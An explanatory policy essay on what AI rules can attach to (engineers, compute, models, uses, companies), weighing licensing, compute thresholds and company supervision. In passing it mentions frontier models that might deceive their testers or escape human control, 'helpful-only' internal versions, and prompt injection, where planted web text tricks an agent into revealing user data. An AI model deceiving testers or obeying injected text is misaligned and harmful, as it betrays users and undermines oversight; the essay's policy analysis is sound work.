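# People, models, compute or deployments as the object of AI oversight

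## What an AI rule can attach to, and how to compare the options

Through oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), governments try to prevent the making and use of AI systems from causing serious harm. They do this with rules, and every rule has an object, which may be a person, a company, a model, a quantity of computing power or a particular use. Legislators have tried most of these. *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The press calls all of them "AI legislation", though a ban on sexual deepfakes has little in common with a reporting duty for the makers of the largest models.

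A hospital is already subject to rules of each kind. A medical board licenses the doctor. A drug regulator approves the drug before the doctor may prescribe it. The radiotherapy department keeps an inventory of its radioactive material, which inspectors can check against what is there. A health authority grants the permit to run a service such as transplant surgery. The organisation that owns the hospital hires the doctor, buys the drug and holds the permit, and it can itself be fined or sued. These rules guard against different failures, so an inventory that reveals a missing radiation source does not stop a drunk surgeon from operating.

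The AI counterparts are licences for engineers, approval of models, a register of chips, permits for particular uses, and supervision of companies.

### From staff and chips to customers

Most of the recent debate is about general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software. Older systems typically did one job, such as scoring loan applications. Building a general-purpose system starts with researchers who design the model, engineers who run the training, and data workers who gather, clean and label the examples. A licence for individuals would apply at this stage.

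The next thing a rule can attach to is the chips used to train a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers own their processors and others rent them from cloud companies. Export controls, registers of data centres and identity checks on people who rent computing power all apply at this stage, before any model exists.

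A model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine the weights by training on narrower data (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run or alter the model.

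Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A law can impose duties that begin at a chosen total. One Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Ten thousand of them would need ten weeks to reach 1.9 × 10²⁵.

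Developers test the model as they refine it. Government bodies, including the Commerce Department's US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test some models. An approval rule would require developers to get permission after this testing and before release. Customers use an AI system, which combines the model with a chat window, filters against harmful requests, and tools such as web access. For example, ChatGPT is a system built around models such as GPT-5. When the added software lets the model plan and act over many steps, people call the system an agent.

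A rule that applies only at release may come late, because a company can use its own model internally before release or without ever releasing it. Customers, journalists and outside researchers do not see this internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that it often involves fewer safeguards, including the use of "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs.

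A developer that releases a model with closed weights keeps the file and lets customers send requests through a website or programming interface, so it can still restrict or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the file instead, the model has open weights, and nobody can recall the copies. Either way, answering each request takes computing power, called inference compute, and the amount has grown as newer "reasoning" models work through long intermediate steps before replying. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by public release or in a particular product or task. Permits for particular uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, bind the businesses and professionals who use the model for those purposes.

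Developers with far fewer chips can also gain much of a leading model's ability through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because somebody has to train the teacher first.

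Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes models up to one year behind the state of the art on a broad suite of tests. Toner and Fist, who wrote up a series of expert workshops in 2023, noted that the term can also mean any model above a fixed level of risk. Under that definition, frontier models would eventually include models far behind the best. Frontier developers are the companies that train frontier models. A rule on the company can cover every stage from hiring to release, which is much of the case for company-based rules.

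### Trigger, duty and point of enforcement

People often name a rule after its trigger, the test that decides whether the rule applies. This causes a lot of confusion, because the trigger, the duty and the point of enforcement may all concern different objects. The duty is what the rule requires and of whom, and the point of enforcement is where somebody can see a breach and act on it.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations of compute. According to Heim and Koessler, the company that provides the model must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Calling this a compute rule describes how a company comes under the law but not what the law requires of it.

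A rule can place a duty on one company and rely on another to enforce it. Curl and Rozenshtein note that some researchers want to require a licence for very large training runs, with cloud companies refusing to start a run until the government has approved it. The amount of compute would trigger the rule and the developer would have to get approval, but the cloud company would enforce it.

A rule can fail because its enforcement doesn't cover the risk it is meant to address. A proposed US law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, calls for assessing whether AI systems might escape human control. But according to Kwon and Casper, its enforcement applies only once a company releases a system externally. A company that kept its most capable system in-house would still run that risk, and the bill would give officials no power to act.

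### Two ways of dividing the options

Curl and Rozenshtein sort the options by actor. Their chain has seven stages: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, firms that build applications on the models, platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, and end users. Individual engineers have no stage of their own. Because one company can occupy several stages, Curl and Rozenshtein want lawmakers to write rules for roles rather than firms. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and offers applications.

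The paper's main finding about the chain is that rules are blunt near its start and precise near its end. A limit on chip exports restricts medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons work. A rule on users or platforms can allow satire while prohibiting deception, but enforcing it requires monitoring an enormous number of individual uses, some by people who are anonymous or abroad.

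*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned from a group of academics, gives a second way to divide AI rules, by what triggers them. It defines a threshold as a decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value, and it distinguishes four types of threshold.

| Threshold on | Possible measure for AI | Example from another field | When the figure is first available |
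|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US firms with at most 10 employees need not keep certain injury logs | Before training |
| Cost | Training compute | US permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant | As an estimate, before training |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | A US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
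| Impact | Number of commercial users | Closer EU scrutiny of online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

The last column limits what a rule can demand. A duty to screen training data is of little use if the developer learns that it is over the threshold only once it has customers. It also matters whether an outsider can check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier New York AI policy that let companies decide whether it covered them, which led to widespread "null compliance".

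They recommend choosing a measure that fits the rule's purpose, such as head count or revenue to spare start-ups, test results to prevent misuse, or number of users to address broad dependence on one model. They caution against ordinary measures of company size, because a small firm can build a very influential model and a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

### What escape costs, and who would notice

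Neither scheme ranks the options. Two of the features that Heim and Koessler look for in a compute threshold can be used to compare any objects of oversight: how hard each is to circumvent and how well it tracks risk.

Evading a rule means avoiding it while still doing what it was meant to govern. A developer who stays under a compute threshold but still gets the same dangerous abilities has evaded the rule. If the developer stays under it by training a smaller model that turns out weaker, that is roughly what the legislators hoped for. Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds are fairly hard to evade in this sense, because cutting compute generally cuts ability too. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, but Heim and Koessler class this as gradual technical progress, not active circumvention.

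Toner and Fist give an example from banking. US financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers avoid being reported by moving a large sum in several smaller transactions, which takes only a few more trips to the bank.

Evasion can also be lawful. EU legislation on genetically modified crops targeted plants altered by recombinant DNA technology, which joins genetic material in the laboratory. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) recounts how seed producers then turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, to breed useful traits. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the ones the legislation targeted.

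The evasion test therefore depends on how much money, time or ability someone would lose by evading the rule, and on whether anybody would notice. Detection probably deserves more attention than it gets. Curl and Rozenshtein cite deterrence research finding that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, and certainty depends on detection. A customs officer can establish whether a shipment of chips crossed a border. It is much harder to establish whether a company follows its published safety practices internally. That usually takes a whistleblower, an audit or an investigation, and an agency with the staff to pursue it.

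### Misses and false alarms

Risk tracking is how closely the cases a rule catches match the cases that are dangerous. A miss is a dangerous case that the rule fails to catch, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it catches. Wang and colleagues illustrate both with compute thresholds: a misinformation bot that needed little computing slips under the line, while a harmless climate model that needed a lot lands above it. As fractions:

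- miss rate = dangerous cases the rule fails to catch ÷ all dangerous cases
- false-alarm rate = harmless cases the rule catches ÷ all harmless cases

Suppose 200 new models appear in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. A rule catches 27 models, of which 8 are dangerous and 19 are harmless. It misses 2 of the 10 dangerous models, a miss rate of 20 per cent, and catches 19 of the 190 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Even with this fairly low false-alarm rate, about 70 per cent of the models it catches (19 of 27) are harmless, because harmless models are much more common than dangerous ones.

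If a legislator raises the threshold until the rule catches 10 models, 5 dangerous and 5 harmless, the false-alarm rate falls to 5/190, under 3 per cent, but the miss rate rises to 5/10. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the legislator needs a measure that tracks danger more closely.

In practice, nobody can calculate what share of dangerous models a rule misses, because there is no agreed list of such models. There is also a dispute over whether a model can be dangerous in itself. Wang and colleagues think that risk comes mostly from use. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants, so they think a rule on the model as such ends up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would keep technical triggers as a last resort, for severe and plausible risks that come from the technology itself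 and that rules on use cannot practically address. Even then, the benefits would have to outweigh the harms.

Heim and Koessler would start with the technical trigger and then study each model more closely to decide which safeguards it needs, though they too think that most AI requirements should not depend on compute. The two camps disagree less about catastrophic risks than they seem to. On biased hiring or bad legal advice, Wang and colleagues have the stronger argument, because an inspector can learn almost nothing about either from the size of a training run.

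A control can be hard to escape but track harm poorly, or the reverse, because the two tests depend on different properties of its object. Controls are hard to escape when the object is physical, scarce and easy to count, and they track harm well when the object is close to the harm. Few objects have both properties. A register of large chip clusters would be hard to dodge, but officials could not use it to tell whether a given cluster was being used to design medicines or weapons. A ban on using AI to design a pathogen would apply almost entirely to dangerous activity, but people could break it in private, on a copy of a model that no one else can see.

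Evasion also worsens tracking over time. If the developers of three of the eight dangerous models covered in the example get below the threshold, the miss rate rises from 2/10 to 5/10 without any change in the law. Developers of harmless models have less reason to hide, so they mostly remain covered.

The third thing to weigh is the burden each false alarm puts on harmless activity, which the false-alarm rate does not measure. A rate of 10 per cent imposes little burden if the 19 harmless developers each have to send in a notification, but a very heavy one if each has to wait six months for permission. Heim and Koessler accordingly accept a crude trigger for notification and evaluation, but would generally not use it to decide which safeguards a model must finally have. Large companies can also absorb the expense of extensive testing more easily than small ones, as Curl and Rozenshtein observe,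 so heavy duties can concentrate the market. A compute trigger reduces this problem somewhat, since anyone who reaches it has already spent a great deal on chips.

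## Licensing the people who build AI

A practitioner licence reserves an activity for people an authority has approved. Candidates must pass an entry test. Licence holders must work to a standard of care, and a board or regulator can discipline them or take the licence away. Anyone who does the reserved work without a licence breaks the law, even if the work is good and harms nobody. Doctors, lawyers and airline pilots work under such licences. So do nuclear reactor operators, whose scheme is probably the most exacting in the United States.

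### Reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each nuclear plant and, separately, each person who runs it. The NRC's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* requires a personal license for a narrow activity, moving any control that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity (how fast the chain reaction grows or dies away). A senior operator may also direct other people who do this.

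A candidate for a reactor operator's license needs the plant that will employ them to request the exam, certify that they have finished the plant's training program, and show that it needs another operator. The candidate must already have carried out at least five significant control manipulations, on the plant or on a simulator that matches it. The written exam samples 14 topics, from reactor physics to emergency procedures, with seven more for senior operators. In the operating test, examiners also look at how the candidate works as part of a control-room team. The plant may write these exams, to NRC criteria and with NRC approval. A candidate who fails must wait two months before applying again, six months after a second failure, and two years after a third.

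A reactor operator's licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers specified controls at a named facility. Its holder can't transfer it, and it expires after six years or as soon as the holder leaves that employer. To stay active, an operator at a power plant must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators retake the operating test every year and regularly rehearse failures such as a loss of coolant. When trainees use a simulator for their required control manipulations, its physics must match the plant's most recent fuel load. The NRC can revoke a licence for a false statement in the application, for breaking the rules, or for any conduct it finds hazardous to safe operation.

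Reactor operator licensing is very hard to evade because operators can only do the work in a control room, and the company that controls access to that room could lose its own licence. Trainees may operate the controls only under the direction and in the presence of a licensed operator.

A medical licence is looser because it covers a wide range of work, most of which no inspector sees, and the doctor keeps it when changing hospitals. State boards investigate complaints and can impose anything from a fine to revocation, but they often lack the staff to do this well. This matters for AI because the leading proposal for licensing the people who build it is modelled on medicine.

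### A medical model for AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes requiring a licence to build commercial AI products. A federal board would define the profession, set entry requirements and, with professional associations, write technical and ethical standards. Engineers who broke these standards would face a disciplinary tribunal. People harmed by a system could also sue its engineers for malpractice, and could not waive that right by contract. The proposal differs from a pledge, such as the "Hinton Oath" for young engineers in TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, because engineers who broke a pledge would have no licence to lose.

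Sharma attributes harmful AI to bad engineering decisions, which engineers make because they don't know better or because their employers tell them to. Her leading example is the hundreds of COVID-19 tools that developers produced in 2020, some of which they built, tested and deployed within four weeks. One review she cites examined 62 models for diagnosing patients or predicting their outcomes and found none fit for clinical use. The developers had made basic errors in training and testing, and a licensing exam might well have screened out some of these developers.

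Developers' ignorance explains the failings of those tools much better than it explains the failings of frontier models. Frontier developers hire some of the best-trained people in the field, and their models still misbehave in ways that nobody knows how to prevent reliably. A licensing exam can't test whether applicants know how to reliably prevent this misbehavior, because nobody does.

Sharma's argument about employers is stronger. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would amount to malpractice. Similarly, she argues, Meta couldn't force its engineers to openly release a highly capable model if their profession prohibited it. But the profession would have to adopt that prohibition first. By her own account, a few wealthy companies hold most of the expertise, and in 2021 more than twice as many new AI PhDs went into industry as into academia. Those companies'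 employees would make up much of the profession and would probably shape its rules. She wants equal numbers of practising and non-practising members on the board, which would help somewhat, though the non-practising members would still depend on the others for technical advice.

The plan's limited scope is its most awkward part for anyone worried about frontier models. Sharma exempts academic research and open-source work, arguing that a doctor doing laboratory research isn't practising medicine either. She also lets the board decide whether compiling training data or testing models counts as AI engineering. If the board counted a frontier developer's training runs and internal use as research, the licence wouldn't cover some of the most dangerous work in the industry.

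The policy adviser David Evan Harris mentioned the proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing, according to a Fordham University blog. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) wrote in *Licensing AI Engineers* that he was "not sure it's feasible today".

### Whether engineers have a standard to meet

A disciplinary board needs a standard to measure conduct against. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), the legal scholar Bryan Choi examines the same problem in the courts. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. In a malpractice case against a doctor, it decides only whether the doctor departed from customary practice. Other doctors testify as expert witnesses about what that practice is, and the jury may not second-guess it. A doctor who followed a respectable minority school of thought has a defence.

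The difference between reasonable care and customary care matters most when every developer skips the same precaution. A jury applying reasonable care can find all of them careless, while a jury applying customary care has to accept the omission. Professional status can therefore protect engineers as much as it disciplines them, and Sharma presents this to engineers as a benefit. But on Jotwell, a site where legal academics discuss new scholarship, a review of Choi's article points out that customary care would also give legal force to the ethical principles that AI developers have so far adopted voluntarily.

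Choi reserved malpractice law's customary standard for work that meets three conditions: practitioners must rely on judgement because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes must be unavoidable, and society must need the service anyway. He doubted that AI modelling qualified. Modellers choose a network structure, a learning algorithm and some initial settings, and they gather data, but they mostly reuse what worked before. He expected experts to converge on common methods, after which ordinary negligence law would be enough. Until then he preferred strict liability, under which the builder pays for harm whether or not anyone was careless, partly because AI was not yet an essential service, a judgement that already looks dated. He also rejected the idea that a licence makes an occupation a profession in law, because courts can apply the malpractice standard to unlicensed occupations and don't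 have to apply it to licensed ones.

Later the same year, Choi (2024) seemed more favorable to the customary standard in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, because practices were still changing fast. He also pointed out a weakness in strict liability. It is supposed to make the better-informed party use its knowledge to prevent harm, but if AI developers don't know how to prevent the harm, strict liability only punishes them.

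The two scholars agree that the written standards are thin. Sharma calls those from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Association for Computing Machinery "threadbare" compared with psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts spent six years preparing. Choi quotes NIST's admission that experts do not agree on how to measure AI risks. Sharma thinks licensing could force the field to mature, as it did in medicine. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write. Doctors campaigned for compulsory licences while their schools were still adding basic science.

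Her analogy works for ordinary products. A board could require developers of a diagnostic tool to test it on patients whose records they had not used in training, and could strike off those who did not. A board could also require record-keeping and a list of tests for a frontier model that might deceive its testers, but there is no established procedure it could prescribe to make the model safe.

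### Who answers for a team's work

Hundreds of people may contribute to one model. Sharma finds a precedent in the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The primary engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that the engineer in charge of that part would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers held instead that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Under Sharma's proposal, whoever gives an AI model final approval would likewise be responsible for everything from the choice of data to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

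That settles whom to punish, but it doesn't give the signatory a way to know that the model is safe. Here the comparison with buildings fails. An engineer can calculate the load on a walkway from the drawings, but nobody can work out from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation. A conscientious signatory would have to rely on tests that colleagues had designed or refuse to sign anything.

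Lawsuits against individuals face similar problems. Choi thinks it will often be easy to show that an AI system caused an injury, as when a self-driving car hits a barrier. It is harder to hold the original developer responsible when someone else has retrained the model and changed its behaviour. Companies might also hand data work to outside contractors and disclaim responsibility for it. If the law treated engineers as professionals, each would probably need malpractice insurance. Insurers did not offer this when Choi wrote, and they would have to price it by trial and error.

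A more modest option is to name one senior person for each important function. British financial regulation already does this through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, under which regulators can penalise a named manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority for guidance on managers' responsibilities under the regime when a firm's AI causes harm. The request concerned banks and insurers that use AI, but a government could apply the same approach to companies that build it. A named executive can stop a release, which most engineers can't, and couldn't plausibly claim to be just one of hundreds of people who worked on it.

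Security vetting also focuses on individuals. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes background checks on staff who could read or change the weights of unreleased models. These checks suit the insider risk fairly well, because only people with access can steal or sabotage the weights from inside, but they don't assess whether the model is safe.

### The software engineering exam

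The United States has already tried licensing software engineers. Texas recognised software engineering as a licensed discipline in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of computer scientists, opposed such licences as premature. In 2013 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which sets the exams for American engineering licences, introduced a software engineering exam. The council discontinued it after the April 2019 sitting, by which time 81 people had taken it over five sittings.

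The United States had more than a million software developers at the time. Hardly any of them needed the licence, because most states exempt engineers who work in-house on their employer's products, which is also why most American engineers of every kind hold no licence. Sharma describes licensing as normal in every other branch of engineering. That is true of engineers who sign off bridges and public buildings, but a frontier developer's staff would be more like the engineers inside a car or aircraft company. An AI licence would cover almost none of them unless it dropped the usual exemption, which would make it stricter than American practice elsewhere in engineering.

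The failed exam shows that developers won't volunteer for a licence they don't need. It doesn't show whether a compulsory licence would improve their work, so the evidence on that has to come from other occupations. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing*, found that stricter licensing improved quality in only two of the twelve studies it reviewed, while it usually raised prices. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle found that new US Air Force recruits from states with stricter rules for dentists had no better dental health. But Anderson and colleagues found that deaths among mothers fell by roughly 7 per cent where American states and cities began to require licences for midwives between 1900 and 1940.

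Sharma considers the evidence against licensing weak, and points out that even severe critics accept licensing where customers can't judge quality. The studies may also conflict less than they seem to. The dentists had all met some minimum standard already, whereas many early midwives had no formal training, and licensing set a minimum standard for them for the first time. A start-up selling its first diagnostic tool to hospitals could resemble those midwives, but the people who train frontier models probably do not.

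Licensing AI engineers now would also require deciding how to treat those already at work. Choi suggests easing their admission through a form of diploma privilege, which lets people with certain credentials enter a profession without the usual exam. This would calm fears that licensing would shrink the workforce while other countries raced ahead. It would also exempt the people who build today's frontier models from that exam.

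### Export control and nationality

Governments already use export law to control who may do some technical work. If an American chip company shows controlled design data to an engineer in its California office who is an Indian citizen, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. If the company would need a licence to send the data to India, it needs one before showing it to the engineer. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, people with asylum or information that has already been published. Employers petitioning for several common types of work visa must certify whether they will need such a licence.

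In October 2022 the US Commerce Department extended its controls on what foreigners may learn to cover the work of Americans as well. "US persons", who include citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, needed a licence to support the development or production of chips at Chinese factories that make the most advanced kinds, even if they used no American technology. Within days ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing chips, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. A year later the department exempted people working for companies based in the United States or in close allies, so the rule then applied mainly to those working for Chinese firms.

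In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have applied the same idea to AI by prohibiting Americans from helping to develop it in China. Nationality was also an issue in a June 2026 directive on foreign nationals' use of Anthropic models.

These rules depend on a person's citizenship and on who would gain from the work, whereas a practitioner licence depends on competence. Those criteria are a crude guide to danger, since nearly all the foreign engineers covered by the deemed-export rule are harmless. They do fit the narrow aim of keeping know-how from a rival state, and a control on people can take effect within a week when employers fear the penalty, as happened with the US-persons rule. However, much AI research is already public, and the deemed-export rule doesn't apply to it.

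### How people would get round an AI licence

An American licensing requirement would not bind engineers in London or Singapore. A company could cheaply employ an unlicensed team there and send the finished code to its data centre in Texas. That is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up citizenship to escape the US-persons rule. Congress could respond by requiring a licensed engineer's signature on every model sold in the United States. This would close much of the gap, but the requirement would then apply only when a model is sold, so it would not cover models used only inside the company.

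People can also work under somebody else's licence, often lawfully. In a civil engineering firm, one licensed engineer typically signs for drawings made by unlicensed juniors. Some engineers sign without having supervised the work, a practice called plan stamping, and state boards discipline them for it. The reactor rules prevent this by requiring the supervisor to be present. An AI company with one licence-holder for every 200 staff would have a signature on each model but very little supervision of the work. An inspector could count the licences in an afternoon but would need much longer to establish who had reviewed what.

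An AI licensing board might discipline people weakly even for clear breaches. Sharma acknowledges that medical boards lack the money and staff to monitor doctors, and quotes a description of their discipline as "too slow, too secret, too soft". She proposes funding the AI board properly and perhaps giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. Unlike a patient, who knows which doctor treated them, someone harmed by a chatbot's advice does not know who trained it. Complaints would therefore have to come mostly from colleagues, who work for the same employer as the person they report.

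The licence would also track risk poorly, because it stays the same when its holder moves from a music recommender to a model that could help design a pathogen. It would cover many engineers whose work is harmless but miss a hobbyist who alters an open-weight model at home. A special tier for staff who run frontier training or have access to the weights would cover far fewer of those engineers. That tier would need a definition of "frontier", presumably based on training compute or test results, so the personal licence would depend on a threshold taken from rules that regulate compute or models.

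### When AI agents do the work

Everything so far assumes that people do the reserved work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how much of the company's own research its AI agents do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person.

| Research task | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
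|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, and at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring a run is the AI development work most like a shift in a reactor control room, so it would be natural to reserve it for licensed people, but agents already do it better than the other work.

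Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development" and that top researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. In September, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the agents produced more than three days of research output for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure, 3.1 workdays, measures how long the agents ran, not how much science they produced. Over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on which agents succeeded.

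Lawmakers could treat an agent as a trainee and require a licensed engineer to direct it. The reactor rule would also require the engineer to be present, which would be hard to meet given how much work agents do. At 3.1 workdays of agent activity for each human workday, agents do about 25 hours of work during an engineer's eight-hour day. If checking the work takes a quarter as long as doing it, the engineer spends more than six hours a day checking. If the ratio of agent to human workdays doubled, checking would take more than 12 hours, and the engineer would have to let some of the work through unread.

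A licence could instead reserve a few decisions for people, such as starting a large training run, changing the safety tests or giving an agent more permissions. These decisions are easier to log than supervision, and an inspector could check afterwards who had approved each one. The licensed person would still rely on results that agents had produced and, increasingly, summarised. An exam would have to test whether candidates can tell when such a summary is wrong. Sharma and Choi both wrote before these figures existed, and neither proposes a way to test this.

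## Supervising the companies that build frontier models

Company supervision puts the legal duties on the organisation that decides how a frontier model is tested and released. The company sets the budget for safety tests, decides who may access the model's weights and picks the release date. It can also overrule an engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe model, or give the work to somebody else. A government defines which companies the rules cover, requires them to manage certain risks, and has somebody check that they do.

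American legislators have mostly chosen to regulate the companies that build frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier developers, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further. The fullest case for this approach is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar.

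### Why regulate the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan start from dangers that nobody would find by examining a single model and that rules on models don't cover. If a developer discovers a much better training method and guards it badly, a foreign government could steal the method and build powerful models of its own, even though the developer's models haven't changed. A company might also fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch such problems.

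Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with two models. One is a highly capable agent deliberately built without dangerous biological data, and the other is much weaker but has some of that data. Each might look acceptable when tested alone, but someone with access to both could do serious harm. A legislator could address this by regulating systems instead of models, but that still wouldn't cover the stolen method or the saboteur.

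Ball and Ramakrishnan's next premise is that firms change more slowly than models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performs better when it uses more inference compute on a problem, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under California's 2024 bill SB 1047. The list of leading companies changed far less over the same period. Ball and Ramakrishnan put it at five to ten American firms, and they think a legislator with no technical background can follow those firms' spending more easily than their training methods.

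The premise holds for most of the leading companies, but not all. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by early 2025 it had a model that could compete with the best. A supervisor who reviewed the list of firms every three years might have missed xAI's entire rise.

Placing duties on the company also avoids the need to define a "new model". Developers constantly adjust a model's weights and the software around it, so a law that requires a disclosure for every new model has to specify which adjustments make a model new. A supervised company could instead report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. It would also report major decisions between those reports, however it labels them.

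Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest choosing which firms to cover by how much they spend. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending lets a regulator step in before a well-funded newcomer has trained anything. A spending threshold also spares small firms the paperwork and lets a government with few technical experts concentrate them on a handful of companies. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and they would also consider a trigger based on compute spending alone.

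If a law covers a company only once somebody discovers that its model has a dangerous ability, such as deceiving its developers, the company has a reason not to look for such abilities. A trigger based on the company's spending avoids this perverse incentive. But spending reveals very little about what the company is building, so this trigger suits duties to investigate and disclose better than it suits a ban.

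### What bank supervisors see and miss

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks and insurers, which American law regulates largely as institutions. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, whereas a deposit can become unsafe overnight if the bank mismanages the rest of its business. They think a widely used AI system is more like the deposit, since attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it. In prompt injection, for instance, someone plants text on a web page that tricks an AI agent into revealing its user's data. The developer has to keep monitoring and repairing the system for as long as people use it.

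Bank supervisors read a bank's confidential records, question its managers, and rate how it handles its capital, cash and risks. They don't approve each loan. When they find a weakness, they notify the bank in writing and expect it to fix the problem. If it doesn't, they can escalate to formal orders and fines. Larger banks generally face stricter rules and closer attention.

This system failed at Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, although supervisors knew about many of the bank's problems. The bank had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the review the Federal Reserve published that April. Supervisors had spent more than seven months drafting a further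 enforcement action and had not delivered it. Depositors then withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. The bank's assets had also tripled in two years, from $71 billion to $211 billion, and it came under the strictest supervision after it had taken on many of the risks.

Supervisors can also understand one part of a company but miss the risk in another. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks, was responsible for supervising all of the insurer AIG because AIG owned a small savings bank. The office didn't grasp how much AIG's derivatives unit could lose. The federal government eventually committed about $182 billion to rescuing AIG.

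Supervising an AI developer would probably be harder than supervising a bank. A bank examiner can estimate what a two-point rise in interest rates would do to a bond portfolio, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for a model that might deceive its testers. A frontier developer can also change its main product in a few weeks, so if supervisors took seven months to draft a letter, the company might already have replaced the model they were writing about.

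### Three state laws

California's law, SB 53, followed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, fines under SB 1047 could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of a model's compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, takes what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes as "a very light-touch approach".

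SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A covered developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

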